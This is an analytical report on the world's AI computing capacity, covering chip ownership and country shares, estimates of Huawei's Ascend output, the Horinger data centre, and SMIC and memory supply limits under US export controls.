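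Public figures for 2026 are less consistent. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that the more than 60 large data centres on Epoch AI's July list represented about 12 million H100e, or roughly 27% of the computing power in use worldwide. That implies a world stock of about 44 million H100e, but some of the sites were still under construction, so the comparison may mix planned and existing chips. If the stock grew from 20 million H100e at the end of 2025 at the 2.6-fold annual rate that Epoch AI reported in November, it would have reached only about 32 million by the middle of 2026.

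Epoch AI has published two growth rates that differ because they measure different quantities over different periods. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, published in January 2026, found that the world's total AI computing power had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, published in October, found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year from 2024 on. The first rate includes the boom of 2023, when the computing power sold each quarter grew roughly 6-fold as companies bought H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

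When sales growth slows, the stock's growth slows later, because each new year's sales are still large compared with everything sold before. The stock grew 2.6-fold in the latest year, already close to the 2.5-fold growth in sales. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant. They may only reflect buyers being between two generations of chips, since Nvidia had not recorded any sales of Rubin, Blackwell's successor, by the end of July 2026.

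Google's purchases show how quickly such numbers go out of date. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with a combined computing power of 2 million H100e, twice that of the previous quarter. All the TPUs Google had at the end of 2025 came to almost 4 million H100e, so one quarter's shipments equaled about half of that total.

### Which companies own the chips

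Epoch AI counts Google as the owner of all TPUs up to the end of 2025 and Amazon as the owner of all Trainiums, because each company bought the chips for its own data centres. It assigns all of Huawei's Ascends to Chinese customers, because there is no evidence of significant sales outside China. Nvidia's chips are harder to assign to owners, because Nvidia has many customers and sells to many of them through server makers.

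Nvidia told investors that "large cloud service providers" accounted for about 50% of its data centre revenue in most quarters of 2025. The researchers take the phrase to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle but not Meta, which has no cloud business, so the share of all five hyperscalers must have been higher. They use analysts' estimates to divide the revenue among the five companies. Omdia, a market research firm, estimated that Microsoft bought 485,000 Nvidia chips in 2024, Meta 224,000, Amazon 196,000, Google 169,000 and Oracle 125,000.

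They then check the result against each company's spending on buildings and equipment. In 2024 Meta accounted for about 11% of Nvidia's data centre revenue. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia chips would have made up a smaller part of Meta's spending than the year before, which is hard to believe given how quickly Meta was expanding its AI data centres. The researchers therefore raise their estimate of Meta's 2025 share to about 13%.

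Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI computing power by the end of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, or a little more than 1 million H100 equivalents, which was less than any of the top American hyperscalers owned. The Chinese share has fallen over time, although this alone doesn't show that the export controls worked. Other AI developers, smaller cloud companies and buyers in the rest of the world owned the remaining quarter or so.

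The Chinese figure covers Ascends and the chips that Nvidia and AMD sold openly to customers in mainland China. For Nvidia, the researchers use the revenue the company reported from the A800, H800 and H20, and from A100s it sold there before the controls. The world total includes smuggled chips, because Nvidia received the money for them, but the researchers count them as owned outside China.

China's share in the owners data is much larger when chips are measured by the electricity they draw instead of their computing power. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, a projection of computing power by region, puts the electricity share at around 11%, which means Chinese companies' chips use about twice as much power per H100e as the world average. The imports data gives a similar share, 10%, but it measures computing power and is higher than the computing-power share in the owners data for other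 reasons.

### Which countries the chips end up in

An owner's nationality is a poor guide to where a chip is, since American hyperscalers often build data centres abroad. Customs records can help locate chips, because almost every accelerator crosses a border. The Taiwanese news report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) explains that companies package nearly all advanced AI chips, joining the logic dies and memory, in Taiwan. Taiwan's export records and other countries' import records therefore cover most of the world's supply. They don't include chips that China makes for itself, so Epoch AI adds an estimate of domestic production.

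Customs forms state a category of goods, a value and the countries involved, but usually not the model of chip inside a server. Many chips also pass through other countries before they reach the one where they will be used. A factory in Mexico may build Taiwanese chips into servers and ship them to Texas, and an analyst who looked only at imports would place those chips in Mexico. *Trade in AI-Related Products* (Waugh, 2026) found that Mexico and Taiwan account for about half of all American trade in such goods. To work out where chips end up, an analyst has to subtract what each country sends on from what it imports.

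Two countries sometimes report very different amounts for the same trade. According to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Juniewicz interprets the gap as consistent with smuggling. Estimates of China's share of the world's chips can therefore depend on which country's records researchers use.

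According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI computing power delivered since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. Epoch AI published these shares on 27 October 2026 and last updated the data on 12 November. The American share is rising, and the United States received 78% of new computing power in the first half of 2026.

China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, according to the same news report, against about 10% of the computing power. The average chip in China is therefore roughly half as powerful as the average elsewhere:

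$$\frac{10\% \,/\, 18\%}{90\% \,/\, 82\%} \approx 0.5$$

Export controls are one reason, since they limited Nvidia to selling weaker chips in China. Analysts estimated that Nvidia shipped about 1 million H20s in 2024, which together have as much computing power as 150,000 H100s.

Epoch AI's older list of large clusters, which are groups of accelerators that work together at one site, supports the American share better than the Chinese one. In May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power on that list and China had 15%. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used the cluster data in a study of AI investment, warned that the Chinese figures include only verified systems and are a lower bound.

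The list is also missing many clusters in other countries, and China's share of it depends on how completely those countries are covered, so China's true share isn't necessarily above 15%. The cluster figure is also older, and a lot of new American capacity has come online since. The imports data should be the better guide, because they don't depend on finding the data centres.

### Europe, the Gulf and Southeast Asia

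The United States accounts for 72% of the computing power delivered since 2022 and China for 10%, which leaves about 18% for all other countries, including those in Europe, the Gulf and Southeast Asia, as well as Japan, South Korea, India and Canada. Newer deliveries are even more concentrated in the United States. In the first half of 2026, only 22% went to other countries, including China.

In the cluster data for May 2025, the rest of the world's share is even smaller, about a tenth. Epoch AI notes that Germany, Japan and France, which have long run some of the leading scientific supercomputers, have only a marginal place in the data. American companies build most of the large AI clusters, and mostly in the United States.

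The order among the other regions could change quickly, because one very large site can have more computing power than a mid-sized country has now. Europe 2031 lists announced projects of a gigawatt or more, totaling 5 gigawatts in the United Arab Emirates, 5 in India, 4 in South Korea and 3.5 in Saudi Arabia. With similar plans in Canada and Brazil, the total is almost 24 gigawatts, more than the 21 gigawatts it forecasts for all of Europe by 2031. It forecasts that countries outside the United States, China and Europe will have around 11% of the world's computing power by the end of the decade. Companies often delay or shrink such projects, so these figures are better evidence of ambitions than of where chips will be.

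### Why China's share is 5% in one dataset and 10% in the other

The owners data give China just over 5% of the world's computing power, and the imports data about 10%. The two datasets measure different things:

| | AI Chip Owners (April 2026) | AI Chip Imports (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| A chip counts as Chinese if | a company based in China owns it | it ended up in China |
| Period | 2022 to the end of 2025 | 2022 to at least mid-2026 |
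| Chips from Chinese designers | Huawei only | China's domestic production |
| Smuggled chips | left out | included where customs records show them |
| China's share | just over 5% | about 10% |

The difference between owning and hosting chips probably matters little. Foreign companies' chips in China raise the imports figure and Chinese companies' chips abroad lower it, but Epoch AI thinks most Chinese-owned chips are in China.

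The longer period doesn't explain the gap either. The United States received a larger share in the first half of 2026 than in the years before, so adding those months would more likely have lowered China's share than raised it.

Smuggled chips could account for most of the difference. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The world total stays the same when these chips move from other owners to China, so with the median estimate China's share becomes:

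$$\frac{1.05 + 0.66}{20} \approx 8.5\%$$

The numbers in the fraction are in millions of H100e. China's share is about 7% under the low estimate and about 13% under the high one.

The gap between 8.5% and 10% for China is roughly 300,000 H100e. Some of it could be chips from Cambricon, which the owners data did not cover in April, and from other Chinese designers, if the figure for domestic production includes them. The rest may be rounding. Epoch AI describes its median smuggling estimate as roughly a third of China's total computing power, which would make that total about 2 million H100e, or 10% of the world's 20 million.

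This explanation works only if the smuggled chips appear in China's customs records. Many of them may, because a smuggler has to deceive the American authorities but not necessarily the Chinese ones. For example, China recorded imports of servers from Malaysia that Malaysia had not recorded as exports. Chips that enter under a false description or in someone's luggage would still be missing, so the import data would also understate what China has. Chinese-made chips would then have to account for more of the gap between the two figures.

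Both datasets leave out the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, so a Chinese company could double the computing power it uses through such rentals without changing either percentage.

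## Huawei's share of the tracked stock

Huawei does not publish how many Ascend chips it sells, so Epoch AI multiplies other analysts' estimates of that number by a range of chip speeds. This gives about 710,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) for 2024 and 2025 together. At the end of 2025, that was about 3.6% of the tracked stock, meaning the accelerators in Epoch AI's sales database. The same chips made up about two thirds of the computing power that Chinese companies had bought openly or got from Huawei.

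### How many Ascends Huawei shipped

In 2024 Huawei's main AI chip was the Ascend 910B. Most of the estimates Epoch AI collected for that year are close together. The Chinese news outlet 36kr reported about 400,000 shipments, and the research firms SemiAnalysis and Bernstein each estimated 450,000. The Financial Times estimate was far lower, at 200,000. Epoch AI uses 400,000 and adds 50,000 of the newer 910C, a figure that comes only from SemiAnalysis.

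Analysts disagree more about 2025, especially about how far Huawei had switched from the 910B to the 910C, which has two logic dies and is more than twice as fast. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* put the year's shipments at 805,000 Ascends, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. Bernstein expected 350,000 of each chip. Bloomberg reported about 300,000 910Cs, and the US Commerce Department put the total for all Ascends at 200,000.

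Epoch AI chose estimates of 200,000 910Bs and 600,000 910Cs. It trusts SemiAnalysis more than the other sources because the firm specialises in semiconductors and published far more detail, while the other figures were public only through press reports. The 2025 total is therefore largely SemiAnalysis's estimate, made before the year ended.

### From chips to computing power

The speeds are uncertain too, because Huawei sells several variants of the 910B and published specifications differ. The table shows the range of speeds for each of the two chips and the resulting H100e per chip.

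| Chip | Trillion operations per second, 16-bit | Trillion operations per second, 8-bit | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910B | 280–400 | 560–800 | 0.28–0.40 |
| Ascend 910C | 780–800 | about 1,500–1,600 | 0.76–0.81 |

Epoch AI combines the ranges with a Monte Carlo model. Many times over, the model draws random values from the ranges for each chip's speed and the number sold, then multiplies them. The median of the results is the central estimate, and the middle 90% form the interval.

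| Year | H100e from 910B | H100e from 910C | Total | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 140,000 | 40,000 | 180,000 | 130,000–240,000 |
| 2025 | 70,000 | 460,000 | 530,000 | 450,000–620,000 |

The number of chips rose by less than 80% in 2025, but their computing power almost tripled because most of them were now 910Cs.

Huawei's 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, shows how much the choice of precision can matter. It counts as about half an H100, but it does 2,000 trillion operations per second with 4-bit numbers, which the H100 cannot process natively. A developer whose model works well at 4 bits can therefore get about the same peak speed from a 950 as from an H100 working at 8 bits. This may be why the Tom's Hardware article *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* places one version of the 950 between the H100 and the H200.

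### Why other estimates differ

Converting the rival estimates for 2025 into H100e makes some of the disagreements larger. The last column of the table is calculated at 0.34 H100e per 910B and 0.78 per 910C, except in the last row, which gives the result of Epoch AI's own model.

| Estimate for 2025 | 910B | 910C | All Ascends | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 | 560,000 |
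| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 | 390,000 |
| Bloomberg | not given | 300,000 | not given | 230,000 plus any 910Bs |
| US Commerce Department | not given | not given | 200,000 | 70,000–160,000 |
| Epoch AI | 200,000 | 600,000 | 800,000 | 530,000 |

Bernstein estimates only 13% fewer chips than SemiAnalysis but 30% less computing power. The computing power estimate falls below Epoch AI's 90% interval, which starts at 450,000 H100e. The interval is probably too narrow, since it gives little weight to the possibility that SemiAnalysis is wrong about the mix of chips.

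Epoch AI suggests that the Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 covers only chips made entirely within China, which would exclude the many 910Cs with foreign dies or memory. If so, the count is a better guide to what Huawei can make by itself. The larger estimate is the right one for the installed base, because a 910C with a Taiwanese die works just as well as one with a Chinese die.

The 800,000 chips Epoch AI counts contain 1.4 million logic dies, because each 910C has two. Mistaking a count of dies for a count of finished 910Cs therefore doubles the estimate of computing power.

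Production and sales can also differ within a year. Cambricon reported making 127,673 chips in 2025 and selling 117,436, or 8% fewer. No such figures exist for Huawei, but a gap of that size would matter less than the disagreement over the 910C.

Huawei looks much larger when measured by number of chips than by computing power. According to Epoch AI, Huawei produced 800,000 Ascends in 2025 while Nvidia sold 4.5 million chips, a ratio of about one to six. In computing power, the ratio was about one to 22 in the last quarter of the year, based on figures in Voronoi's *Ranked*, a chart of the largest suppliers. DIGITIMES (2026), a Taiwanese research firm, forecasts that Chinese vendors will have about 13% of the world market for high-end accelerators in 2026, which is also much higher than their share of computing power. The firm's growth rate implies that all Chinese vendors together shipped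 about 900,000 such chips in 2025. Epoch AI's numbers for Huawei and Cambricon alone add up to 910,000, so DIGITIMES probably counts fewer Ascends or has a stricter definition of "high-end".

The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* gives the widest gap between Huawei and Nvidia. It argues that even if Huawei increased its production a hundredfold by 2027, it would make less than half as much as Nvidia, which implies a ratio of more than 200 to one. The ratio is this large partly because it compares Huawei's earlier output with Nvidia's output in 2027. But 200 times Huawei's 530,000 H100e is 106 million, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make nearly 100 million a year only by 2028, so the Council must also be using a lower estimate of Huawei's output.

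### Huawei's share of the world's chips

Huawei's share of the tracked stock at the end of 2025 is:

$$\frac{180{,}000 + 530{,}000}{20{,}000{,}000} \approx 3.6\%$$

Adding the low ends and the high ends of the two intervals gives a range of 2.9% to 4.3% for Huawei's share. The database leaves out chips from Meta, Microsoft, Intel and several start-ups, which Epoch AI thinks make up less than 10% of the world's computing power. Including them would lower Huawei's share to no less than 3.2%. Counting the missing Ascends from before 2024 would raise it slightly, but Epoch AI believes the vast majority of Ascends are newer.

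Epoch AI puts world sales in 2025 at "over 10M" H100e, so Huawei's share of that year's sales was at most 5.3%. It was probably nearer 4%, because the five largest designers shipped about 4.5 million H100e in the last quarter, which implies a total of roughly 13 million for the year at a growth rate of 2.5-fold a year.

Voronoi's chart gives Huawei 132,000 H100e in that last quarter, or 2.9% of the total. This is almost exactly a quarter of Huawei's estimate for the whole year, so Epoch AI probably divided the annual figure by four. The quarterly data therefore can't show whether Ascend sales sped up or slowed down during 2025, but they show how quickly the rest of the market was growing.

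The numbers for 2026 are projections. If the world's stock keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, it will rise from about 32 million H100e in mid-2026 to about 52 million at the end of the year. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce roughly 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and the full version of their analysis puts Huawei's output at 880,000 H100e. Adding half of that output to Huawei's stock by midyear leaves its share at 3.6%, and adding all of it by December lowers the share to about 3.1%.

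### Huawei's share of China's chips

Huawei's share within China depends mostly on what one counts besides openly purchased chips. All percentages in this table are calculations for the end of 2025.

| What the total includes | Total in H100e | Huawei's share |
|---|---|---|
| Ascends and chips that Nvidia and AMD sold openly in China | 1.05 million | 68% |
| The same plus Cambricon | 1.09 million | 65% |
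| The same plus smuggled chips (median estimate) | 1.75 million | 41% |
| 10% of the world's stock, China's share in the imports data | 2 million | 36% |

Cambricon changes little. It sold about 135,000 of its main AI chip in 2024 and 2025, but each one counts for only 0.26 H100e.

Smuggled chips make a much larger difference, and their number is very uncertain. Huawei's share is 52% if smuggling was at the low end of Epoch AI's range and 26% if it was at the high end. Huawei may therefore not have supplied most of the chips China has, though it supplied most of those China made itself or obtained lawfully. Adding the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad would lower its share further.

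The calculation also assumes that the Ascends stayed in China, as Epoch AI (2026) does for lack of evidence to the contrary. A modest export deal would hardly change the result. For example, 20,000 910Cs sold abroad would amount to about 16,000 H100e, or 2% of Huawei's total.

### Memory bandwidth

Huawei's Ascend chips compare somewhat better with Nvidia's on memory bandwidth than on arithmetic. The 910C moves 3.2 terabytes a second, almost as much as the H100's 3.35. Newer Nvidia chips are well ahead, and the B200 moves 8 terabytes a second, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*.

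If the 910B has half the memory bandwidth of the 910C, as its single die suggests, all the Ascends from 2024 and 2025 together have as much bandwidth as about 900,000 H100s, but only as much computing power as 710,000. The world's other chips vary, but the H100 and B200 have about the same bandwidth per unit of computing power. If the rest of the stock resembled them, Huawei's share of the world's memory bandwidth would be about 4.5%, not much higher than its 3.6% share of computing power.

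In China, Huawei ranks ahead of Nvidia when the tracked chips are measured by computing power, but behind it when they are measured by memory. Nvidia sold at least 1.4 million H20s there in 2024 and early 2025, and the H20 is much stronger in memory than in computing power.

| | H20s | Ascends |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power, in H100s | 210,000 | 710,000 |
| Memory bandwidth, in H100s | 1.7 million | 900,000 |

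Huawei accounted for at most 35% of the bandwidth that it and Nvidia had openly supplied to China, and slightly less if we count Nvidia's older A800s and H800s. Nvidia's H20s may well have been more useful than Huawei's Ascends to a company that mainly runs chatbots, but the Ascends added much more for training, where arithmetic speed matters more.

### The Inference Performance Index

A large model is often too big for one chip, so several chips share it and exchange intermediate results for every word they produce. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an Inference Performance Index that counts this communication along with arithmetic and memory. The index is a better measure than H100e for companies whose main cost is serving users or running AI agents.

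The index gives new chips a lot of credit, which is why the growth that Epoch AI found in the capacity to run agents, 4.6-fold in a year, is so much higher than the 2.6-fold growth in computing power. If capacity simply adds up across chips, each H100e added during that year contributed

$$\frac{4.6 - 1}{2.6 - 1} = 2.25$$

times as much capacity as an H100e in the older stock. Most of the new chips were Blackwells and recent TPUs.

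The index's effect on Huawei's share depends on whether Ascends perform like old chips or new ones. If they provide as much capacity per H100e as the average chip of a year earlier, Huawei's share would fall from 3.6% to about 2%. This is a reasonable guess for Ascends in ordinary servers, because the 910C's memory resembles that of the H100, a chip from 2022. Ascends in Huawei's larger systems may do better, because those systems have much faster connections.

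### What CloudMatrix 384 adds

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 connects its Ascend 910C chips so closely that software can treat them almost as one machine. Forrester's *Huawei Just Raised The Stakes* describes a network that uses 6,912 optical modules and also connects 192 CPUs. Each 910C can send 400 gigabytes a second to any other, even when all of them are sending at once.

The network in Nvidia's NVL72 is faster than Huawei's but connects fewer chips. Each of its 72 Blackwell chips can send 900 gigabytes a second within the rack, but only 100 gigabytes a second to chips in other racks. Huawei's network is less than half as fast for a job that fits on 72 chips, and four times as fast for one that needs several hundred. But fewer jobs need that many Blackwells, because each chip is much more powerful. Two NVL72 racks have more computing power than one CloudMatrix, which has about 300 H100e.

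A large network helps most with "mixture of experts" models, which consist of many sub-networks called experts and use only a few of them for each word. Forrester reports that Huawei's software can spread such a model over 320 dies, with one expert on each. Each die then has less of the model to store and read, which partly makes up for its weakness, but the chips have to send each other a great many small messages.

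According to Tom's Hardware, the system performs about 300,000 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, roughly 1.8 times as many as an NVL72, but draws nearly four times the power. Each operation therefore takes more than twice as much electricity. A participant in the LessWrong forum discussion *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* estimates that the system is also about half as cost-efficient as what American companies can buy.

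Connecting the chips doesn't change Huawei's total in H100e, since 384 chips have the same peak speed with or without a network. But it can raise the share of that peak speed that users get in practice. Epoch AI thinks this could credibly narrow the gap with Nvidia, but finds too little evidence from production use to assume that it closes the gap.

### How much of the peak speed users get

Software is the largest unknown. It determines how a model is divided among chips, when data moves and how long each chip sits idle. Even on identical hardware, the choice of software for running a model can change its speed more than tenfold, according to Epoch AI. Nvidia's CUDA has had years of fixes and added tools, while Huawei's equivalent, CANN, came out in 2018 and has had far fewer users.

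Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable. In the best-known failure, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even after Huawei sent engineers to help, and went back to Nvidia.

More recent evidence is better for Huawei. On 30 September 2026, DeepSeek released Ascend support for six of its programming tools and libraries, several of which control the chip's most time-consuming calculations. Shan and Patel (*The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, 2026) call Huawei's ecosystem "already mature and well developed" and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2028 or even 2027. In December, DeepSeek published the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Ascends for customers (TechNode, *DeepSeek opens production inference code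 for Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026).

Separating training from running models makes the two judgements easier to reconcile. DeepSeek's failure was in training, where thousands of chips have to work together for weeks. Its published code is for running a finished model, which needs fewer chips at a time and tolerates faults better. DeepSeek also has unusually good engineers. Other companies can now copy their work, but only for models that resemble DeepSeek's. Meituan, a delivery company, claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines this claim and several others.

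Nobody has published a reliable average for the fraction of peak speed that installed Ascend chips achieve. If that fraction were half of Nvidia's, Huawei's effective share of the world's stock would be about 1.8% instead of 3.6%. If DeepSeek's code spreads, the effective share could rise without Huawei selling more chips.

### The data centre in Horinger

Satellite images can help locate Ascend chips. Huawei's flagship AI data centre is in Horinger, near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that it holds 910B and 910C chips equivalent to 81,000 H100s, uses 170 megawatts for its computing equipment and cost $6.4 billion.

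The estimate starts from the cooling equipment, because nearly all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat and the machines that remove it usually stand outside or on the roof. Epoch AI compared specifications for hundreds of cooling products and found that the number and diameter of the fans, along with the size of the unit, predict how much heat it can remove. Analysts count the units in a high-resolution image and calculate:

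$$\text{IT power} = \frac{\text{cooling capacity per unit} \times \text{number of units}}{\text{cooling overhead}}$$

IT power is the electricity for servers and network equipment. The overhead in the formula accounts for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. The next step turns the power into a number of chips:

$$\text{chips} = \frac{\text{IT power}}{\text{power per chip} \times 1.74}$$

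The factor of 1.74 covers the processors, memory and network equipment around each accelerator. Epoch AI took it from Nvidia's NVL72 and uses it for other companies' servers, so it may not fit Huawei's systems well. Multiplying the number of chips by their speed gives the computing power. For Horinger, the researchers also assume that about 76% of the racks are in use, the rate reported for the surrounding development zone.

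Each building is dated from signs that it is running, such as water vapour above the cooling towers and cars parked in front. In some images the fans have coloured smears, which indicate that the blades were turning.

| Date | What the images showed | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | builders clearing the land | 0 |
| June 2025 | Building 1 running | 19,000 |
| May 2026 | Building 4 running | 41,000 |
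| August 2026 | Building 5 running | 81,000 |

Epoch AI expects Building 2 to bring the total to 104,000 in late December 2026 and Building 6, with the new Ascend 950, to bring it to 141,000 in early 2028. The estimate excludes the northern part of the campus, which lacks the kind of cooling AI servers need.

In theory, the true cooling capacity could be as little as half or as much as twice what the model predicts, but in the cases Epoch AI could check, the model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of the reference value. Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For Horinger, that gives a range of roughly 58,000 to 113,000 H100e, which doesn't include uncertainty about the type of chip or the empty racks.

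Even the high end is small next to the largest American sites. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) puts Horinger at roughly 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. That implies about 1.2 million H100e for Colossus 2, which is more computing power than all the Ascend chips Huawei shipped in 2024 and 2025 combined.

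Horinger draws about 2.1 kilowatts per H100e, while a site full of Nvidia's Blackwells would need less than 0.8. The same 170 megawatts would therefore provide well over twice the computing power with Blackwells, so electricity is not what limits Horinger.

Horinger may not be the largest site with Ascends. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes another campus in Inner Mongolia with an estimated 123,000 H100e, possibly for ByteDance. Together with Horinger's first building, it would account for a fifth of Huawei's total at the end of 2025, which is plausible for two large campuses. However, the images show cooling units, not chips, and Epoch AI infers the chip type from what was available at the time. If the Ulanqab campus is full of 910Cs, it has about 157,000 of them, nearly a quarter of all those Huawei had shipped by the end of 2025. That is a lot for one customer at one site, so some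 of the racks may be empty or hold other companies' chips.

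## What limits Huawei's production

To make an Ascend chip, Huawei needs logic dies, memory and a packaging plant that can join them. US controls restrict its supply of both dies and memory, but in 2026 memory is the tighter limit. Huawei relied heavily on parts from Taiwan and South Korea in 2024 and 2025, and its stocks of those parts are running out.

### Logic dies from TSMC

The controls bar TSMC from making advanced AI chips for Huawei, so Huawei ordered them through intermediaries. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 Huawei bought roughly $500 million worth of 7-nanometre wafers through one of them, Sophgo, which Epoch AI calls a shell company. (A wafer is the silicon disc on which a factory prints dies.) SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in all.

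Epoch AI counts 600,000 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs for 2024 and 2025 together, and expects another 430,000 910Cs in 2026. At one die per 910B and two per 910C, these chips contain about 2.8 million dies. Epoch AI assumes that one chip in five fails in packaging, which raises the number of dies Huawei needs to about 3.5 million. TSMC's dies could cover more than 80% of that, so SMIC may have supplied only a small part. The Council on Foreign Relations raises the possibility that TSMC made all of them, noting that the Ascend 950, which depends on SMIC, has less computing power than the earlier 910C.

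### Why SMIC's dies are less dense and more often defective

A lithography machine projects the circuit pattern onto the wafer with light, and shorter wavelengths can print finer lines. Export controls keep ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines out of China, so SMIC uses older machines with a longer wavelength. To print its finest layers, it has to split the pattern into several parts and expose the wafer once for each. Each extra exposure takes more machine time and adds a chance of misalignment. SemiAnalysis notes that an older ASML model, which some SMIC factories may still buy, can still print 7-nanometre-class chips.

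SMIC's best process in mass production, N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin. SMIC's next process should increase density by about 20%, but TSMC is improving too, and Epoch AI expects TSMC's density to remain roughly twice SMIC's through 2030. SMIC is also behind in energy efficiency, according to Lee's *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (2026), which covers a teardown of a Huawei phone processor that uses N+3.

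Yield, the share of dies that work, falls steeply as dies get larger, because a single defect can ruin the whole die. If defects land at random, a common approximation is:

$$\text{yield} = e^{-D \times A}$$

Here D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the area of the die. In Epoch AI's example, if 70% of the dies for a 137-square-millimetre Huawei phone chip work, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would work at the same defect rate. The table applies this rate to the 910C and the 950, ignoring the space lost at the wafer's edge.

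| Chip | Area of each die (mm²) | Yield | Good dies per wafer | H100e per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 665 | 18% | 19 | 7 |
| Ascend 950 | 400 | 35% | 62 | 16 |

Both chips use two dies, and at this defect rate the weaker 950 gives Huawei more than twice as much computing power from each wafer. SMIC's true defect rate isn't public, and a lower one would shrink the advantage of small dies.

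### Whether SMIC has capacity to spare

SemiAnalysis argued in September 2025 that logic dies would soon stop being Huawei's bottleneck. It put SMIC's capacity for chips of 7 nanometres and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called these figures conservative.

A rough calculation suggests that Huawei's Ascend 950s will need a small share of SMIC's capacity in 2026. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.07 million of them that year, which requires 2.1 million dies, or 2.7 million including packaging losses. At 62 good dies per wafer, that takes about 3,600 wafers a month, or 6% of SMIC's capacity. At half the yield, it would take 12%. Huawei is also equipping its own factories, on which SemiAnalysis estimates it spent $7.3 billion in 2024.

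Reports from 2026 make supply look tighter. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes SMIC's limited output as a more immediate problem for China than chip design. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that SMIC used 93.7% of its capacity in the second quarter and told customers to expect higher prices. But that rate covers all of SMIC's factories, most of which make older kinds of chips.

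SMIC's revenue reached another record, $3.19 billion, in the third quarter, but this is little evidence about Ascend production either. In the remarks quoted in Ma's *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (2026), the AI-related products that SMIC's co-chief executive mentioned were power, memory and controller chips. Smaller chip designers may well be short of wafers while Huawei, the largest, has enough.

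### The 2024 memory controls and the Korean stockpile

On 2 December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced controls on sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China, with full compliance required from 31 December. Between those dates, according to SemiAnalysis, Samsung sent Chinese buyers 7 million of the 11.4 million stacks it supplied to them in total. Other suppliers and routes brought China's total to 13 million. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) values Samsung's December shipments at about $1.4 billion, or $200 a stack.

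A 910C uses eight 16-gigabyte memory stacks, so 13 million stacks are enough for about 1.6 million chips. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of the stacks, or 166 million gigabytes. Huawei's production in late 2024 and 2025 would have used about 122 million gigabytes, including the memory in chips that failed in packaging. The rest would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs in 2026.

The December 2024 rule also left a gap, because it bans exports of HBM by itself but controls a finished package according to its processor. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) summarises an investigation by the news site The Information into traders who exploit the gap. One smuggler designs processors that are too weak for any data centre and has packaging firms in Taiwan, South Korea and South-East Asia attach Korean memory to them. Couriers carry the packages from Hong Kong to the mainland, where workshops melt the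 solder, lift off the memory and throw the processors away. Many memory stacks crack or warp in the process. The investigation relies heavily on anonymous dealers and gives no figures for how much memory is smuggled.

A broker in Shenzhen said that the price of a unit of HBM3E, the generation of memory used in Nvidia's Blackwell chips, had risen from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 within a year. The Ascend 950DT, the version of the 950 with faster memory, has four stacks, so at that price its memory alone would cost about $16,000.

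Huawei has passed some of the cost on to customers. It now quotes more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for a 950DT, 20% to 50% more than two months earlier, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). Epoch AI had assumed a 950DT price of $20,000, at which Nvidia's B300 offers 3.4 times as much 4-bit computing power per dollar as the 950DT. At the new price, the B300 offers about 6 times as much.

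### Huawei's 2026 output by memory source

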